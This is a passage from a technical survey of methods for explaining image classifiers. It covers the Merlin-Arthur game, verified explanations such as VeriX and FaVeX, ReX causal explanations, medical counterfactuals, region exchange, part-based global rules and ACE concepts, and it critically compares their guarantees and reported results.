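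The precision guarantee carries over in principle, but it is too weak to be useful. Turan and colleagues apply it to one class at a time against all the others. For one of 100 equally common classes, even uninformative selections have an average precision of 0.98, because in most pairs of images neither belongs to the class. A typical class in CIFAR-100 has a completeness error of about 0.17, so the bound is at most 0.83, which is lower than uninformative selections achieve.

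Precision as defined is also uninformative when scores are finely graded. Hardly any two photographs share the same 32 CLIP scores, so a selection of scores almost identifies its image and has a precision near 1 whichever concepts it contains. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that exact matches are too rare to measure precision, and they treat the theory as motivation for the design rather than a guarantee.

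They also tested whether the game protects against shortcuts, using versions of CLEVR-Hans in which an irrelevant property, such as the colour grey, goes with a class in training but not in the test. When every training image contained the shortcut, accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 dropped by 5.2 points in the test, compared with 3.7 for a similar network without the game. With 105 clean images added, about 1% of the data, the drops were 2.3 points with the game and 4.3 without it. Morgana can exploit a misleading feature only if some images show it in the wrong class. A shortcut that always goes with its class in training is informative there, so the game gives Arthur no reason to reject it.

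## Formal, causal and counterfactual explanations that start from a pixel ranking

The Merlin-Arthur guarantee doesn't cover existing classifiers. To explain one, a program can use a pixel ranking to guide a search and check the results on the classifier itself. A poor ranking can slow the search or enlarge the selection, but it can produce a misleading explanation only if the check is too loose.

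### Proving that the other pixels can vary

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) searches for robustly sufficient sets, which are sets of pixels that preserve the label under any allowed change to the other pixels. It uses a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove statements about a network's output. VeriX visits the pixels one at a time and either frees or fixes each one. The verifier checks whether the label can change if this pixel and all those already free each vary by up to ε while the rest keep their values. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, VeriX frees the pixel. Otherwise it fixes the pixel, and the fixed pixels form the explanation. When the verifier finds an altered picture with a different label, VeriX keeps it as a *counterfactual*, an example of a change that would alter the decision.

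VeriX uses a form of occlusion to decide the order in which it visits pixels. It sets each pixel to zero or inverts its brightness, records the drop in the class score, and visits the least sensitive pixels first. Suppose the label leads the next class by 1, and pixels a, b, c and d can reduce this lead by at most 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and that these reductions add up. If VeriX starts with the least sensitive pixels, it frees b, c and d, which together can reduce the lead by 0.9, and fixes only a. In the opposite order, it frees a and must then fix the other three, since freeing any of them would allow a total reduction of 1.2.

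The poor order triples the size of the explanation, but the guarantee that the label will not change is equally strong in both cases. VeriX frees a pixel only after the verifier proves that it can vary together with all the pixels already freed without changing the label. The guarantee also holds if the verifier runs out of time, because VeriX then fixes the pixel. It could fail only if the verifier accepted a false statement as proved.

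On handwritten digits, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels when pixels were taken in order of sensitivity and 294 when they were taken in random order. The times were similar, at 175 and 157 seconds respectively. A faster verifier, which is often inconclusive, cut the time to 106 seconds but raised the average size to 331 pixels.

For traffic signs, ε was only 0.5%, or about one brightness level, so the guarantee covers only changes too small to see. The explanation also depends on ε. In one image of a 0, no change of up to 1% could alter the label, so no pixels had to be held fixed and the explanation was empty.

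Wu and colleagues' robustness figures for VeriX and Anchors refer to different kinds of image changes. They list VeriX as 100% robust to changes of up to ε. For Anchors, they replaced the background with other pictures, and only 37 of 100 digit explanations kept the label through 1,000 tests. These figures don't show how VeriX's explanations would fare on a new background.

Many of the fixed pixels in digit pictures are black, because painting them white could turn a 2 into a 0 or a 3. The rules of the digit debates described earlier kept players from revealing this kind of evidence.

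### Verified explanations for larger networks

Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) speeds up VeriX by testing groups of pixels together and halving a group when the proof fails. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, add three shortcuts in a program called FaVeX. It goes back to testing single pixels once the verifier fails on one, because later groups rarely pass. It also reuses the case distinctions from the previous proof. To find a counterfactual, it starts from the altered picture that came closest to changing the label last time and varies only the newly added pixels.

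On networks with 20 and 100 ReLUs, FaVeX was up to 13 and 16 times as fast as the group search. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, it was 1.8 times as fast as visiting pixels one at a time on digit images, but only about 5% faster on CIFAR-10 photographs.

The large network also required a new definition. With 60 seconds per question and the standard definition, the program spent four hours on each digit and seven on each photograph without finding a single counterfactual. Every fixed pixel was in the explanation only because the verifier had run out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort pixels into three groups:

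- *Invariants* are pixels that the verifier proves can vary together without changing the label.
- *Counterfactuals*, in this definition, are pixels for which it finds an altered picture with another label.
- *Unknowns* are pixels for which it reaches no verdict in time.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and unknowns. Unknown pixels may vary in all later questions, which makes label-changing images easier to find. The next table gives averages for handwritten digits, using the standard definition for the small networks and the new definition for the convolutional ones.

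| Network | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 units | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 units | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 (160 counterfactual) | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 (207 counterfactual) | 74 minutes |

The guarantee for the invariants still holds, but the division of the other pixels is less reliable. In an example with nine features, the standard search proves that feature 8 can vary while features 6, 7 and 9 stay fixed. The new search classes feature 8 as a counterfactual because it also lets the unknown feature 7 vary. De Palma and colleagues regard counterfactual features as more important than unknown ones, but feature 8's group depends on the verifier's time limit.

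A poor pixel order makes these explanations larger and slower to compute. For traffic signs on the network with 100 ReLUs, VeriX's original order produced explanations of 852 pixels in 117 seconds. Two newer orders produced explanations of fewer than 300 pixels in about 30 seconds or less. They score each pixel by how far the label's logit, or its lead over the other classes, could fall if that pixel took any allowed value. This score is much closer to what the verifier must prove than the effect of one replacement value is.

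Even with a good pixel order, the explanations for CIFAR-10 on the largest network covered 733 of 1,024 pixels. The guarantee is valid, but a viewer learns little from it about where the evidence lies. The convolutional networks were also trained to make verification easier, so ordinary networks of that size would probably be harder to explain.

### Building a ranking from altered pictures

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a tool that needs only a classifier's outputs. ReX cuts an image into four parts, covers every combination of them with a baseline value, and records which altered images keep the label. It then subdivides the parts in the successful combinations and tests again. By default it repeats this from 20 random partitions and merges the results into one score per pixel.

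The score measures *responsibility*, a notion from the theory of causation. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains that a part that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each has a responsibility of 1/5. In the earlier example with f = 2 max(a, b) + c and a threshold of 2, pixels a and b each score 1. Pixel c, which occlusion ranked first, scores at most ½ because it never produces the label alone.

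ReX then runs the search described earlier, adding pixels to a baseline image in rank order until the classifier returns the original label. A poor ranking can produce a larger or different set, but the set is always sufficient because adding every pixel restores the original image. The sets are not guaranteed to be minimal, but Chockler and colleagues report that they average 3% to 5% of the image, smaller than those from the other tools they tested that use only the classifier's outputs.

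Sufficiency here is checked against only one baseline. Restoring a few more original pixels can change the label again, as with the ladybug that became an eft. VeriX rules out such label changes within ε. Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to *abductive explanations*, a concept from logic, which must hold for every possible value of the remaining pixels. A set that ReX has checked against a single baseline doesn't meet that condition.

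### Minimal pixel sets in fifteen networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average pixel set covered from 5% of the image for a large ConvNext network to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. It covered 5.4% for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters.

They suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. The sizes may also reflect how well each network handles masked images, which fall outside the training distribution. A network that handles masking poorly will need more of the image to recover its original label, even if it relies on the same evidence as other networks. Repeating the comparison with several baselines would help separate these explanations.

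The networks also selected different pixels. The Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets, ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best networks of each family. Differences in set size explain part of this low agreement. EVA Giant's sets averaged about 5% of the image and Inception V4's about 22%, so their coefficient would be only about 0.38 even if every EVA Giant set lay inside the corresponding Inception V4 set. Two random selections of these sizes would score about 0.08, so 0.14 is still low.

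Low overlap does not prove that two networks rely on different evidence, because ReX returned only one set of pixels per image. If a photograph contains two ladybugs, either one might be enough for each network to produce its label, even though the pixel rankings for the two networks put different ladybugs first. Running each network on the pixels chosen for the other would test this.

Misclassified photographs had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image after adjusting for differences between networks. Carter and colleagues found the opposite in their overinterpretation study, but they used other networks and required a fixed level of confidence, whereas ReX stops as soon as the network gives the original label again. Set size is therefore not yet a reliable sign that a label is wrong.

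### Changing a healthy scan into a diseased one

A sufficient set is less useful when a network finds no tumour, because there is no region to point to. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small change that would make the network report disease. Their program finds the most similar image that the network labels as diseased and takes the pixel values from that image's ReX explanation. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the explanation's centre, and moves the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards those from the explanation. If the label does not change, the program tries a larger rectangle.

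They tested 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the networks had labelled as negative. Using explanations that were both sufficient and necessary, the program changed the label for 85% of the scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. It did so for 67% of the skin lesions within a distance of 0.48. Two methods based on generative models usually needed larger changes. When they allowed a larger distance, the generative methods and simple pasting of the explanation succeeded on more skin lesions, often by replacing much of the picture.

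Each successful change is confirmed by running the network, so poorly chosen values lead to extra changes or a failed search. However, the location comes from another picture or from a clinician, and doesn't show which part of this one the network used. The comparison doesn't include a version that borrows values from randomly chosen pixels of the diseased picture, so it is unclear how much the ReX explanation contributes. The researchers haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for checking a network.

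### Exchanging regions between pictures

When a network confuses two bird species, saliency maps for both labels often cover the whole bird. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) try to find the body parts responsible for the mistake by exchanging regions in the network's last convolutional layer. The method needs the correct label and 20 pictures that the network classified correctly.

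The program scores each cell of the layer's grid by weakening it and measuring the drop in the prediction. It replaces the highest-scoring cell with one from the correctly classified pictures, choosing a cell that resembles the original and raises the probability of the correct class. It then recomputes the scores and repeats the exchange, up to 100 times, until the label is correct. For a picture of a cactus wren that the network had labelled a roadrunner, the final maps link the wrong label to the head and the corrected label to the feet.

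The scoring step multiplies the grid by 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the chosen cell. With the published σ of 0.8, this removes the cell completely but also weakens its direct neighbours by 46%. The score therefore combines the effects of the cell and its surroundings. It measures the effect of removal only from the full grid, although Zhang, Yin and Lee call it an approximate Shapley value. As with occlusion, two features that could replace each other can both score low.

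On bird photographs with ResNet-50, the maps had an insertion area of 43.0%, compared with 41.3% for the best of twelve other methods, and a deletion area of 10.3%, compared with 11.1%. With VGG-16, another method had a clearly higher insertion area, 39.3% against 34.3%. The evidence for the scoring step is mixed. Replacing it with a simpler version lowered the insertion area to 41.7% and gave a deletion area of 10.1%. The paper reports the full method's deletion area as 10.27% in one table and 9.27% in another, so by the first figure the scoring step makes deletion slightly worse.

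Here, a poor ranking can cause delay and also leave an irrelevant cell in the explanation if the program replaced that cell early. The program checks that the label changes, but it does not go back to test whether every exchange was necessary. The network also classifies a grid assembled from several birds, which may not resemble the grid of any real photograph.

### From single pictures to a whole class

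*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) combines sufficient sets from many pictures into short rules about a class. For each picture, the method looks for minimal sets of superpixels that preserve at least 90% of the class score when everything else is blurred. It uses a beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step. It then names the superpixels by matching them to similar pictures in which people have marked parts such as "head" and "wing".

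A greedy procedure selects the rules, each time adding the one that covers the most photographs not yet covered. Suppose {head, beak} is sufficient in six of ten bird photographs, {wing, beak} in five, and {tail} in three. If {wing, beak} adds only one photograph to the first six and {tail} adds three, the procedure selects {head, beak}, then {tail}, then {wing, beak}. The researchers derived such rules from 70% of the photographs in each class and measured how many of the remaining 30% the rules covered.

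The search tests sets directly and doesn't need a saliency map, though it could use a pixel ranking to choose which superpixels to try first. A poor ranking would then slow the search or make it miss some sufficient sets, which could change the final rules.

Naming the parts is a separate source of error. The transferred names were correct for 84% of superpixels on average across 158 classes. If the errors were independent, a rule based on three superpixels would have all three names correct only about 60% of the time. The rules also leave out what the parts look like. {Head, beak} might be sufficient for many kinds of bird, and Rathore and Tadepalli note that one explanation can hold for several classes. High coverage therefore shows which parts recur, but not how the network distinguishes the species.

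### Grouping first and scoring afterwards

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) argues that pixels are the wrong unit for explaining a classifier to people. A useful unit should be meaningful by itself, have examples that resemble each other, and matter to the prediction. A single pixel has no recognisable meaning, while a patch of stripes or a wheel does. The paper also cites an experiment by Been Kim and colleagues in which people who saw identical feature-based explanations confidently reached contradictory conclusions. Neural Concept Verifier moved its game from pixels to concepts partly for similar reasons.

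ACE groups image regions before scoring them. It cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments at three levels of detail and clusters segments that produce similar activity inside the network. It then removes outliers and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. A concept's score is the share of the class's pictures whose class score rises when ACE shifts their internal representation slightly towards that concept.

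Thirty participants tried to pick the odd segment out of six, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled. When asked to name a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. Removing the five highest-scoring concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of 50 training pictures that the researchers inspected.

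These results support the case against single pixels, but a connected set of pixels can also show a jersey. ACE's segments are poorly suited to revealing the scattered pixels that were enough for Carter and colleagues' networks to classify images but meant little to people.

The order of the steps affects which errors a method can correct. VeriX and ReX can recover from a poor ranking because they test the pixels again on the network. ACE discards rare segments before scoring them, so it could drop a watermark that appears in only a few of the 50 pictures, even if the watermark determined the label whenever it was present.
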